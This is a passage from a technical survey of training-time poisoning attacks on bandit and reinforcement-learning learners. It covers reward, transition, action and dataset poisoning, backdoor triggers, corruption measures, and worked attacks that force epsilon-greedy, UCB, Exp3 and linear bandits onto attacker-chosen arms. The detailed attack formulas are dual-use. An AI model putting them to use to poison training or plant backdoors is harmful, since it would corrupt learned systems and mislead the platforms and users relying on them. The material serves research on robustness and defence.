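# Training-time poisoning of rewards, environments and demonstrations in reinforcement learning

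## Bandits, reinforcement learning and what an attacker can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for each one. Engineers use it, or simpler related methods, to choose advertisements, recommend restaurants, steer robots and fine-tune language models. In training-time poisoning, an attacker deliberately alters the program's rewards, the way its environment responds, its stored data or the behaviour of other participants while the program is still learning. As a result, the program learns behaviour that the attacker chose, or simply performs badly.

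On a pay-per-click advertising platform, software picks an ad for each page view, and the platform earns money if the visitor clicks. Nobody knows the click probabilities beforehand, so the software estimates them as it goes. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, describe how click fraud exploits this. A bot makes searches that bring up a certain ad but never clicks on it, so the ad's estimated click rate falls and a competitor's ad takes its place. Fake reviews mislead a restaurant recommendation service in the same way. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything in either case, because the false feedback arrives through the same channel as genuine feedback.

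### The bandit problem

The platform's task is an example of a bandit, a problem in which a learner chooses repeatedly among a fixed set of options, called arms. In each round $t$, from 1 to $T$, the learner picks an arm $a_t$ and sees only that arm's reward. In the stochastic version, each arm $a$ has a fixed average reward $\mu(a)$ that the learner does not know. The best arm is $a^*$, and the gap of any other arm is $\Delta(a) = \mu(a^*) - \mu(a)$. If visitors click on ad A 5% of the time and on ad B 4% of the time, ad A is the best arm and the gap of ad B is 0.01.

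Software that always showed the ad with the higher estimate could get stuck on the worse one. Suppose it shows each ad once, and by luck the visitor who sees B clicks and the visitor who sees A does not. The estimates are now 0 for A and 1 for B. The software then shows only B, whose estimate drifts down towards 0.04 but never reaches zero, so the estimate for A is never corrected. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, make the same point with a doctor, who observes the effects of only the treatments prescribed. A learner therefore has to use some rounds to try arms that look worse (exploration) and the rest to choose the arm that looks best (exploitation). Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, call bandits the most basic sequential decision problems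 with this trade-off. Exploration also gives an attacker an opening, since early estimates rest on a handful of observations and a few false ones can mislead the learner as bad luck did here.

Regret measures how well a learner handles the trade-off. It is the reward lost by not having played the best arm from the start:

$$R_T = T\mu(a^*) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

A platform stuck on ad B loses 0.01 clicks per page view, or 100 clicks over 10,000 views, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$. A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than $T$, written $o(T)$. Such a learner still has regret, but its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If regret were $\sqrt{T}$, for instance, it would be 100 after 10,000 rounds (0.01 per round) and 1,000 after a million (0.001 per round). The guarantee applies to the rewards the learner receives, so an attacker can exploit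 it by making another arm look best. The better the algorithm, the more reliably it moves to that arm.

When someone alters the rewards, regret can be calculated from either the altered or the original rewards. Lykouris and colleagues use the altered ones, on the view that the learner actually receives them. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, use the original ones, which suits a platform that cares about genuine customers. If the largest change to any arm's reward in each round, summed over all rounds, is $C$, the two regrets differ by at most $2C$, because the best arm's total and the learner's total each change by at most $C$.

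### States, policies and values

Picking one ad does not change which ads are available at the next page view. In many other tasks, an action affects which choices are available later, and researchers model these tasks as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of then moving to state $s'$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

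In a simple example, a learner manages a shop whose shelf is either empty or full. An episode lasts two days and begins with an empty shelf. Each day the learner orders stock or waits. Ordering costs 1 and fills the shelf by the next morning. A full shelf brings in 3 that day, and an empty one brings in nothing. Waiting gives a higher reward on the first day, 0 against −1, but ordering is better over the two days because the full shelf earns 3 on the second day.

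Two functions express this. The value $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the total reward that a learner can expect from step $h$ to the end of the episode if it starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The Q-value $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total if the learner first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q_h^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V_{h+1}^\pi(s')\right].$$

If the learner behaves sensibly on day two, the Q-value of ordering on day one is $-1 + 3 = 2$ and that of waiting is $0 + 0 = 0$. The optimal policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state. As in bandits, regret is the sum, over episodes, of the optimal policy's value minus the value of the policy the learner followed. Here each episode of waiting adds 2 to the regret. A bandit is the special case with a single state and a single step.

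Some tasks never end, so a plain sum of rewards would grow without limit. The usual remedy is to multiply a reward $n$ steps away by $\gamma^n$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) instead use the average reward per step in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, which they think is better suited to cyclic tasks such as inventory management.

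A learner does not start out with the Q-values and has to estimate them. Q-learning, one of the standard methods in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), keeps a table of estimates and adjusts one entry after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right],$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. In both forms the update depends on the recorded state, action, reward and next state, and an attacker can tamper with any of the four.

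### Where an attacker can step in

In each training step, the learner reads the state and chooses an action. The environment carries out the action, returns a reward and moves to a new state, and the learner stores the result and updates its estimates. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) models the attacker as a man in the middle between the learner and the environment. When the learner chooses $a$, the attacker may substitute $a^o$, and the environment responds to $a^o$. The attacker may also add $\epsilon$ to the reward. The learner does not observe the substitution, so it records $r(s,a^o) + \epsilon$ as the reward for $a$.

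In the shop, an attacker who wants the learner to wait can use reward poisoning. Recording a reward of −4 for ordering, instead of −1, lowers the Q-value of ordering to $-4 + 3 = -1$, below the 0 for waiting. The attacker can also change the transition by holding up the delivery. The shop then pays 1 and its shelf stays empty, so ordering is again worth −1. Environment poisoning is the general term for changing the rewards or the transition probabilities of the environment in which the learner trains. Rakhsha and colleagues point out that transitions are the more natural target for inventories, where supply and demand drive the state. Cancelling each order without the learner's knowledge is a weaker attack. The learner records "order" but the shop waits, so ordering has a value of 0, the same as waiting. As Rangi and colleagues observe, an attacker who swaps actions can only give one action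 the consequences of another existing action, while one who controls transitions does not have this limit. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies action-swapping attacks.

An attacker can poison training by altering the recorded data, without changing the environment. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024) describes an attacker that rewrites the reward and the next state in the data that the learner collects. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) give examples from a recommendation service in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*. Blocking or faking a user's click alters the reward, raising a teenager's recorded age alters the state, and adding an item to the list of recommendations alters the action.

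An attacker can also change data after the step is over. Many algorithms store whole episodes before learning from them, and an attacker inside the training machine can edit them there. Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy from a fixed dataset without acting in the environment, so an attacker needs to edit the data only once, before training begins. Imitation learning uses demonstrations, which are recordings of someone performing the task. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. It uses no rewards, so an attacker targets the recorded states and actions instead. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) covers this case.

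When a learner trains alongside another agent, an attacker can influence the learner by changing that agent's behaviour. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a one-shot game. The other agent plays $a$ or $b$. The learner earns 1 for matching it, nothing for failing to match, and a fixed amount between 0 and 1 for sitting out. If the other agent always plays $a$, the learner's best choice is $a$. Without changing the rules or payoffs, an attacker can make the other agent choose by tossing a fair coin. Either action then earns the learner 0.5 on average, so a learner that can earn 0.6 by sitting out will do so.

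### Training time and test time

All of these interventions take place while the policy is being trained. Test-time attacks, also called evasion attacks, are studied separately. In these, the attacker feeds misleading inputs to a trained policy, for example a slightly altered camera image that makes a driving policy turn the wrong way. Removing the altered input restores the correct behaviour because the policy itself has not changed, whereas poisoning changes the policy, so the harm persists after the attack ends.

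An attacker can use a victim's opponent against it during or after training. In earlier work by Gleave and colleagues, the attacker trains the opponent to beat a victim that has finished training. Mohammadi and colleagues contrast this with their own work, in which the attacker controls the opponent during the victim's training so that the victim learns the wrong policy.

Backdoors, also called trojans, are partly training-time and partly test-time attacks. The attacker usually plants a behaviour during training that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present later. Some backdoors do not involve training data. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes one that Vyas and colleagues insert by editing a policy's parameters after training.

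### What the attacker knows and wants

Papers on poisoning differ as much in what they assume the attacker knows as in what they let it change. Rakhsha and colleagues assume an attacker that knows the full MDP but knows nothing about the learner's algorithm except that it is no-regret. Sun and colleagues' attacker never knows the MDP and sees only the learner's experience. In their white-box version, it also knows the learner's algorithm and current policy, while in their black-box version it has to guess the policy. Rangi and colleagues use the same two terms for knowledge of the environment, so by their definition Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker is white-box even though it doesn't know the learner's algorithm. Calling an attack "black-box" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether the attacker lacks knowledge of the environment or of the learner.

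*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and other physical agents, separates attackers with access to the training pipeline from those who can only add poisoned examples to a dataset. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) note that an attacker who waits until an episode ends before editing the record can see how it turned out, unlike one who must decide at each step whether to interfere.

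Most of the theory assumes that the attacker wants the learner to adopt a particular target policy, which in a bandit is a target arm. The attack succeeds if the target policy has a higher value than any other policy under the rewards and transitions that the learner experiences. Some learners never settle on one policy, so for these Rakhsha and colleagues require that the learner deviate from the target policy on a fraction of steps that shrinks to zero.

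Other attackers want only to make the learner's true reward as low as possible. Sun and colleagues consider this the harder aim for an attacker that starts with no knowledge of the environment, because it must first discover the worst behaviour and then lead the learner there.

An attacker who plants a backdoor has two conflicting aims. Let $\delta(s)$ be the state $s$ with the trigger added, and $a^+$ the action the attacker wants. Rathbun and colleagues require that the poisoned policy choose $a^+$ in $\delta(s)$ with high probability, and that its value in ordinary states stay close to that of a cleanly trained policy. If its value in ordinary states dropped, the victim would notice and retrain. The trigger may be a small patch in an image or, in a competitive game, a particular sequence of moves by the opponent.

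### Measuring the size of an attack

Attack cost is the total size of the changes the attacker makes. If $r_t$ is the true reward of the arm the learner picked in round $t$ and $\tilde r_t$ is the reward it received, the cost is $\sum_t |r_t - \tilde r_t|$. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum for reinforcement learning, taken over every step of every episode. Theorists usually ask whether an attack can succeed at a cost of $o(T)$ over $T$ rounds, which means the average change per round tends to zero as $T$ grows.

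A corruption budget, written $C$, is a figure of another kind. It belongs to a defence, and gives the total corruption against which an algorithm's guarantee holds. Lykouris and colleagues add up, over all rounds, the largest change made to any arm:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a |r_t(a) - \tilde r_t(a)| \le C.$$

Total corruption includes changes to arms that the learner did not pick, but attack cost excludes them. Unpicked arms are included because the adversary alters the rewards after the learner sets a probability for each arm but before it draws one. For example, the adversary may know that ad A has a 2% chance of appearing, but not whether it will appear this time. This is weak corruption. Under strong corruption, the adversary acts after seeing the learner's choice. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) also lets the adversary see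 the true reward before deciding how to falsify it.

Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, show that the difference in timing is equivalent to a difference in how corruption is counted. Every adversary can be modelled as preparing a change for each arm in advance. The strong measure is then the sum of the changes to the arms the learner picks, and the weak measure is the sum of the largest prepared change in each round. The strong total can never exceed the weak total for the same attack.

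An example shows how much they can differ. Suppose the software shows ad A on 200 of 10,000 page views, chosen at random, and the attacker wants to lower A's reward by 0.1 each time.

| Measure | Size of this attack |
|---|---|
| Attack cost (strong measure) | 200 × 0.1 = 20 |
| Weak measure | 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000 |
| Number of altered rewards received | 200 |
| Poisoning rate | 200 / 10,000 = 2% |

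An attacker who can see which ad appears interferes 200 times, while one who cannot must prepare the change for every page view. A guarantee that covers weak corruption up to 100 does not apply to this attack, because its weak corruption is 1,000, even though the changes that take effect total only 20. The two totals differ only because the software picks ads at random. If the attacker could predict each choice, it would prepare a change only for the 200 views that matter, and the weak corruption would also be 20.

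Whether the strong or the weak adversary is more realistic depends on the case. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) favours the strong one, because a malicious user sees the recommendation before leaving feedback on it. By that reasoning, a bot that waits to see which ad appears is also a strong adversary, though Lykouris and colleagues give click fraud as the first example for their weak model. Another of their examples, a neighbour's building work that spoils a restaurant for a month, fits the weak model better because the work goes on whether or not the service recommends the restaurant.

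Work on backdoors usually reports the poisoning rate, which is the share of the training data that the attacker alters. The rate doesn't measure the size of the changes. If the attacker in the table had lowered each altered reward by 0.5, the cost would have been 100 and the rate would still have been 2%. Sun and colleagues set separate limits on the number of training rounds that the attacker may alter and the size of the change in any one round.

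When the learner plans from a complete description of the environment, Rakhsha and colleagues measure the size of an attack by the change to the reward table itself, so lowering one entry by 3 counts as 3 however often the learner would later encounter it. Against a learner that gathers its own experience, the same change adds 3 to the total on every visit. Mohammadi and colleagues, whose attacker controls another agent, measure how far that agent departs from its normal policy.

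Notation and terminology vary between papers. Lykouris and colleagues write $C$ for the weak measure, Liu and colleagues write $C$ for the strong one and $C_\infty$ for the weak, and Sun and colleagues write $C$ for a number of training rounds. Wang and colleagues call the weak adversary "medium", while *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the weak adversary "non-cheated" and the strong one "cheated". Papers also differ on whether the learner knows $C$ in advance, which a defender facing real click fraud would not.

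## Forcing a bandit learner to choose one arm

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker that can change only the reward the learner receives. In each round the attacker sees which arm the learner picked and the genuine reward $r_t^0$, then passes on $r_t = r_t^0 - c_t$. The attacker is a strong adversary because it acts after seeing the learner's choice. It wants the learner to pick a target arm, $K$, in all but $o(T)$ of the $T$ rounds, even though another arm is better, while keeping the attack cost $\sum_t |c_t|$ low. Jun and colleagues have in mind large platforms where one program picks the arm, another matches it with the reward and a third updates the estimates. Someone who breaks into the link between these programs could steer readers of one political leaning towards particular news articles, or move most patients in a clinical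 trial onto one treatment.

### An attacker that knows the average rewards

Take two arms with average rewards of 0.9 and 0.4, and an attacker who wants the learner to choose the second. If the attacker knows both averages, it can subtract 0.6 from every reward of the better arm, which is the difference of 0.5 plus a margin of 0.1. The learner then experiences averages of 0.3 and 0.4, and any no-regret learner will settle on the target. With more arms, the attacker subtracts

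$$c_t = \max(\mu_i - \mu_K + \xi,\ 0)$$

whenever the learner picks an arm $i \neq K$, where $\xi$ is the margin, and leaves the target's rewards alone. Jun and colleagues call this the oracle attack.

The total amount by which the attacker must change rewards depends on how often the learner still tries the better arm. In the poisoned problem, each such pull adds 0.1 to the learner's regret, so a learner whose regret grows like $\log T$ can make only on the order of $\log T$ of them. If it makes 200 in 100,000 rounds, the attacker makes 200 changes of 0.6, for a total of 120.

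The attacker could create the same difference by adding 0.6 to each of the target's rewards. But once the attack works, the learner picks the target in almost every round, so the attacker has to change almost every reward. With 99,800 pulls of the target, the changes total 59,880, about 500 times as much as when the attacker lowers the other arms' rewards. The total change in any successful attack of this kind is proportional to $T$, whereas an attacker who lowers the other arms' rewards only has to act when the learner pulls one of those arms. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) cites a related proof by Feng, Parkes and Xu that several standard algorithms withstand an attacker who cannot lower any reward.

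An attacker who doesn't know the arms' average rewards might subtract a constant $A$ from every reward of every non-target arm. Jun and colleagues prove that this succeeds against a learner with logarithmic regret if $A$ exceeds the best arm's lead over the target, and fails if $A$ is smaller. In their simulations with a lead of 1, a constant of 1.2 worked and 0.8 did not. If the best arm averages 0.9 and the target 0.4, subtracting 0.4 leaves the best arm at 0.5, so the learner keeps choosing it and the attack fails despite changing the reward by 0.4 in nearly every round. A larger constant is more likely to exceed the unknown lead, but it can change rewards more than necessary. Subtracting 0.6 would work here, but a third arm averaging 0.5 needs a reduction of only 0.2 to fall 0.1 below the target.

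### Estimating the averages during the attack

The attacker can do better by estimating the averages from the genuine rewards that pass through its hands. It then needs to know how far an estimate may be from the truth. Suppose the noise in the rewards has scale $\sigma$ (for normally distributed rewards, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation). Jun and colleagues use the width

$$\beta(N) = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\,\log\Big(\frac{\pi^2 K N^2}{3\delta}\Big)},$$

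where $N$ is the number of times the learner has pulled the arm, $K$ is also the number of arms, and $\delta$ is a small probability of failure. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives a chance of at most $6\delta/(\pi^2 K N^2)$ that the average of $N$ genuine rewards misses the true mean by $\beta(N)$ or more. Added up over every arm and every $N$, these chances come to $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, then, every average stays within its width of the true mean throughout the attack. For two arms, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the width is 0.31 after one pull, 0.053 after 100 and 0.007 after 10,000.

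The first learner they attack is $\epsilon$-greedy. In round $t$ it picks an arm at random with a small probability $\epsilon_t$, and otherwise picks the arm with the highest average so far. Whenever it picks a non-target arm $i$, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to satisfy

$$\hat\mu_i(t) \le \hat\mu_K(t) - 2\beta(N_K(t)),$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the average that the learner computes from the rewards it received. One reward moves an average only slightly, so the attacker works with totals:

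$$c_t = \max\Big(0,\ N_i(t-1)\,\hat\mu_i(t-1) + r_t^0 - N_i(t)\big[\hat\mu_K(t) - 2\beta(N_K(t))\big]\Big).$$

Suppose the right-hand side of the condition stays at 0.35 for a while. If the first pull of the other arm gives a reward of 0.9, the attacker subtracts 0.55, leaving 0.35. If the second gives 1.0, the total would be 1.35, but only 0.70 is allowed, so the attacker subtracts 0.65. A second reward of 0.3 would need no change.

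The attacker can correct an arm's average only when the learner picks that arm, and it never changes the target's rewards. Between corrections, the target's average can fall by up to two widths, from one width above its true mean to one width below. The factor of 2 in front of $\beta$ allows for this fall, so an arm that the attacker has pushed two widths below the target will still be below it afterwards.

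As a result, $\epsilon$-greedy picks the target whenever it isn't exploring. With the usual choice of $\epsilon_t$ proportional to $1/t$, it explores about $\log T$ times in $T$ rounds. Each exploratory pull of arm $i$ costs the attacker, on average, little more than the arm's lead $D_i = \max(\mu_i - \mu_K, 0)$. Apart from factors of $\log\log T$, the total is

$$O\Big(\sum_i D_i \log T + \sigma K\sqrt{\log T}\Big).$$

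In a simulation where the better arm led by 0.1 and the noise was 0.1, the learner picked the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without the attack.

The other algorithm, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), does not explore at random. After trying each arm once, it picks the arm with the highest score

$$\hat\mu_i(t-1) + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i(t-1)}}.$$

The second term is a bonus for arms that UCB has rarely tried. It grows slowly while an arm sits idle, so UCB returns to every arm from time to time. The attacker leaves the opening round of one pull per arm alone and afterwards holds each non-target arm to $\hat\mu_K - 2\beta(N_K) - m$, where $m$ is an extra margin of its own choosing. UCB picks the arm again only if the bonus outweighs the margin, that is, if $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N_i} > m$. This limits each non-target arm to at most

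$$2 + \frac{9\sigma^2}{m^2}\log T$$

pulls. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and 100,000 rounds, a margin of 0.1 gives a limit of about 106 pulls per arm, and a margin of 1.02 gives a limit of 3.

A larger margin means larger but fewer changes. If $m$ is about as large as $\sigma$, the cost is $O(\sum_i D_i\log T + \sigma K\log T)$, slightly worse than against $\epsilon$-greedy. An attacker who knows $T$ in advance can set $m$ in proportion to $\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$, which reduces the part of the cost that grows with $T$ to $K\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$. The arms' leads then contribute only a fixed amount.

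Jun and colleagues simulated an attack on UCB with two arms over 10 million rounds. The learner picked the target arm in all but two rounds under attack, but in only 156 rounds without it. Most of the total change to the rewards came near the start, because the early changes lowered the better arm's average so much that the target kept the higher score for a very long time.

An attacker can make a single enormous change to a reward only if rewards can take any value. Jun and colleagues note that their analysis assumes this, and that applications with bounded or discrete rewards need a new analysis. On an advertising platform, a reward is a click or no click, so an attacker can erase a click but cannot record a reward of −5.

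### The least an attack on UCB can cost

Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who doesn't know $T$ could also attack UCB with a smaller total change to the rewards than the oracle attack, which needs a total change of order $\log T$. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) showed that this is possible and that the total change can't be reduced much further.

The minimum cost follows from the bonus. If UCB has picked the better arm $n$ times by round $T$, the arm's bonus is $3\sigma\sqrt{\log T/n}$. To keep the arm's score below the target's average, the attacker must have lowered its average by roughly $D + 3\sigma\sqrt{\log T/n}$. Lowering an average of $n$ rewards by that much takes $n$ times as much in total, or

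$$nD + 3\sigma\sqrt{n\log T}.$$

This is smallest when $n = 1$. For a lead of 0.5 and noise of 0.1, it is about 1.5 over 100,000 rounds and 1.7 over 10 million. Zuo proves that, for two arms, a successful attack on UCB must with high probability change the rewards by a total of at least a constant times $D + \sigma\sqrt{\log T}$.

Zuo's attack comes close to this by increasing the margin at every pull. After UCB picks a non-target arm for the $n$th time, the attacker lowers the arm's average reward to at least $3\sigma \times 1.1^n$ below the target's. This margin soon exceeds the bonus, which grows like $\sqrt{\log T}$. By the proof, UCB pulls each non-target arm at most 13 times in 100,000 rounds and 15 times in 10 million. The attacker changes the rewards by a total of order $K\sigma\sqrt{\log T} + \sum_i D_i$, which matches the minimum apart from the number of arms and factors of $\log\log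 T$.

The same shortcut does not work against $\epsilon$-greedy, because its random exploration tries the better arm about $\log T$ times however low the attacker has pushed that arm's average, and the attacker has to cancel the arm's lead each time. Zuo proves that the attacker must change the rewards by a total of at least order $D\log T$, so the total change in the earlier attack by Jun and colleagues is already about as small as possible. Zuo therefore concludes that UCB may be the easiest of the popular algorithms to exploit, since it doesn't randomise.

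### Learners the attacker does not know

These attacks steer an average that the attacker knows the learner will compute, and the attack on UCB also uses UCB's own formula. A real attacker may not know which algorithm a platform runs. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, designed an attack for that case. Their attacker keeps its own averages $\bar\mu$ of the genuine rewards. When the learner picks arm $i \neq K$, the attacker subtracts

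$$c_t = \max\big(0,\ \bar\mu_i(t) - \bar\mu_K(t) + \beta(N_i(t)) + \beta(N_K(t))\big).$$

The attacker lowers each reward from a non-target arm $i$ by the highest lead that arm could plausibly have over the target, given the evidence so far. Each change is large enough on its own to cancel that lead, so the attack does not depend on how the learner combines rewards. With high probability, the attack provably makes any learner with $O(\log T)$ regret pick the target in all but $o(T)$ rounds, while the total change to the rewards also grows like $\log T$.

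The general attack doesn't require knowing the learner's algorithm, but it has to change rewards more. In simulations over 100,000 rounds, its total change to rewards was slightly larger than that of the attack by Jun and colleagues when the learner was $\epsilon$-greedy, and much larger when it was UCB. Liu and Shroff describe their theorem as the first proof that no good bandit algorithm is immune to online poisoning, but it covers only learners with logarithmic regret. Algorithms designed to withstand corruption usually have higher regret and try other arms more often, so an attacker has to change rewards more.

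Many platforms do not update after every click. Liu and Shroff give the example of a news site that collects clicks during the day and updates its algorithm at night, which lets an attacker edit the whole day's data at once. For $\epsilon$-greedy, the attacker minimises the sum of squared edits needed to put the target arm's average reward a margin $\xi$ above every other arm's. This is a quadratic programme with linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly.

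When an attacker edits logged rewards, raising the target arm's rewards can take less change than lowering the other arms' rewards. Suppose the log holds 990 rewards averaging 0.9 from the better arm and 10 averaging 0.4 from the target. The edit that puts the target 0.1 ahead with the smallest sum of squared changes adds 0.594 to each of the target's 10 rewards and subtracts 0.006 from each of the other 990. The attacker makes the large changes only once, to 10 records, whereas an attacker who raises rewards as they arrive must do so again at every later pull of the target.

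Liu and Shroff treated UCB in the same way, with scores in place of averages. Thompson sampling draws a random guess for each arm's average, using the evidence so far, and picks the arm with the highest guess. The exact probability that it picks the target is difficult to compute, so they used a stricter condition that is easy to check. In 1,000 trials with five arms and 1,000 rounds each, all the attacks succeeded. The edits were less than 10% of the size of the original rewards for $\epsilon$-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB.

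### Rewards without a fixed average

In an adversarial bandit, the rewards need not come from any fixed distribution, as when prices or demand shift unpredictably. Researchers usually give each arm a loss between 0 and 1, where lower is better, and measure regret against the best single arm in hindsight. Exp3, a standard algorithm, chooses arms at random and keeps its regret to about $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, whatever the losses are. This guarantee applies to the losses the learner observes, so it may not hold for the true losses if an attacker alters them before the learner sees them.

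*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) shows that an attacker can make a bandit learner choose a target arm in almost every round, even when the learner's regret guarantee holds for any sequence of losses. The attacker knows only that regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $T^p$, for some $p$ between ½ and 1, and must keep the altered losses between 0 and 1. In the easy case, the target's loss is always at least $\rho$ below the maximum of 1. The attacker leaves the target's loss unchanged and reports a loss of 1 for every other arm. The guarantee still holds for the altered losses, and each pull of another arm adds at least $\rho$ to the learner's regret. There can therefore be only about $T^p/\rho$ such pulls, and the total change to the losses is at most about the same.

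If the target's loss is already 1, the attacker cannot make the other arms look any worse, so it has to lower the target's loss in almost every round. Ma and Zhou shrink these reductions over time to limit their total. When $p$ is ½, the best choice caps the target's loss at $1 - t^{-1/4}$ in round $t$, which is 0.9 after 10,000 rounds and about 0.97 after a million. The reductions add up to about $T^{3/4}$, which is $o(T)$. They also prove that an attacker who doesn't know the algorithm must, in the worst case, change the losses by a total of at least the order of $T^p$. Their attack matches this lower bound in the easy case, but a gap remains in the hard one.

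The experiments tested Exp3 and ExpRb, a version of Exp3 built to withstand a fixed budget of corruption, for a million rounds with two arms. The target arm's loss was 0.5 in the easy test and 1 in the hard one, while the other arm's loss was always 0. Without an attack, Exp3 picked the target arm in 1.5% of rounds in the easy test and 0.8% in the hard one.

| Learner | Budget it prepares for | Target picked, easy | Cost, easy | Target picked, hard | Cost, hard |
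|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | none | 98.5% | 14,500 | 92.4% | 114,000 |
| ExpRb | $T^{0.5}$ = 1,000 | 98.3% | 17,300 | 89.7% | 140,000 |
| ExpRb | $T^{0.7}$ ≈ 15,800 | 89.7% | 103,000 | 66.5% | 362,000 |
| ExpRb | $T^{0.9}$ ≈ 251,000 | 63.2% | 368,000 | 50.7% | 515,000 |

In every test of ExpRb, the attacker used more corruption than the learner had prepared for, so the results do not contradict the algorithm's guarantee. They show that when the learner prepares for more corruption, the attacker uses more of it and the attack is less effective.

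Low regret is also a weaker protection in this setting than in the stochastic one. Suppose one arm always has a loss of 1 and the other a loss of $1 - 1/\sqrt{T}$. A learner that always picks the worse arm has a regret of only $\sqrt{T}$, which is within Exp3's normal guarantee. An attacker could therefore make the learner pick that arm in every round without its regret looking unusual. Ma and Zhou give the example of two equally popular products, where a seller who gets the platform to show only one of them does not reduce the platform's clicks.

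### Contextual and linear bandits

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees information called the context before it picks an arm, and the reward depends on both. A news site choosing an article to show, for example, usually knows something about the reader, such as age or reading history. In *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018) attacked such a learner by changing its stored data. They solved a convex optimisation problem to find small changes to past rewards that made the learner pick a chosen arm for a chosen context. On a news site, an attacker can use this to choose which kind of reader sees a particular article.

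Many contextual algorithms assume that rewards are linear, meaning that arm $a$ has an average reward of $x_t^\top\theta_a$, where the context $x_t$ is a list of numbers and $\theta_a$ is a list of weights that the learner has to estimate. LinUCB, the standard algorithm, combines these estimates with a bonus for uncertainty, as UCB does. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Roziere and colleagues, 2020) presents attacks on both the rewards and the contexts. In the reward attack, as described in *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack, 2021), the attacker replaces the reward of every non-target arm with random noise around zero.

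In the context attack, the attacker enlarges the context the learner sees but leaves the reward unchanged. If an arm's weight is 0.8 and the context is 1, the reward is 0.8. If the attacker reports the context as 4, the learner estimates a weight of 0.2 and underestimates the arm's future rewards. The attack needs detailed knowledge of LinUCB and a lower bound on the target's rewards. Garcelon and colleagues prove that the total perturbation grows logarithmically, but their proof covers only genuine contexts that are small enough. In *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, Liu and Lai (2021) instead replace the learner's chosen actions to steer it towards a target arm.

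In Garcelon and colleagues' setting, each arm has its own weights, so a false reward for one arm does not affect the estimates for the others. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) studies a setting where each arm $a$ has a fixed list of features $x_a$ and all arms share one unknown list of weights $\theta^*$. For instance, a platform might describe every film by its genre and length, and learn how much its users value each feature. A false reward for one film changes what the learner expects from all of them, which can make an attack impossible.

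Their example has three arms with features $(0,1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(-1,2)$, and true weights $(1,1)$, so the average rewards are 1, 3 and 1. The attacker wants the learner to pick the first arm almost always. Because the attacker can change rewards only to a limited extent, it must leave that arm's rewards unchanged in most rounds. The learner therefore finds that the first arm's average reward is 1, so the second weight must be 1. If the attacker makes the first weight appear to be $w$, the other arms appear to have average rewards of $2 + w$ and $2 - w$. These add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more, and the first arm cannot look best. Without the third arm, the attacker could falsify rewards to suggest the weights $(-2, 1)$, under which the second arm's average reward is 0 and the first arm's is still 1.

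The general test works in the same way. Let $\tilde x$ be the target's features. The learner will discover the part of $\theta^*$ that points in the direction of $\tilde x$, written $\theta_\parallel^*$, but the attacker can falsify the part at right angles to it, $\theta_\perp$. The test finds the largest margin $g$ by which the target can be made to look best:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise } \; & g \\
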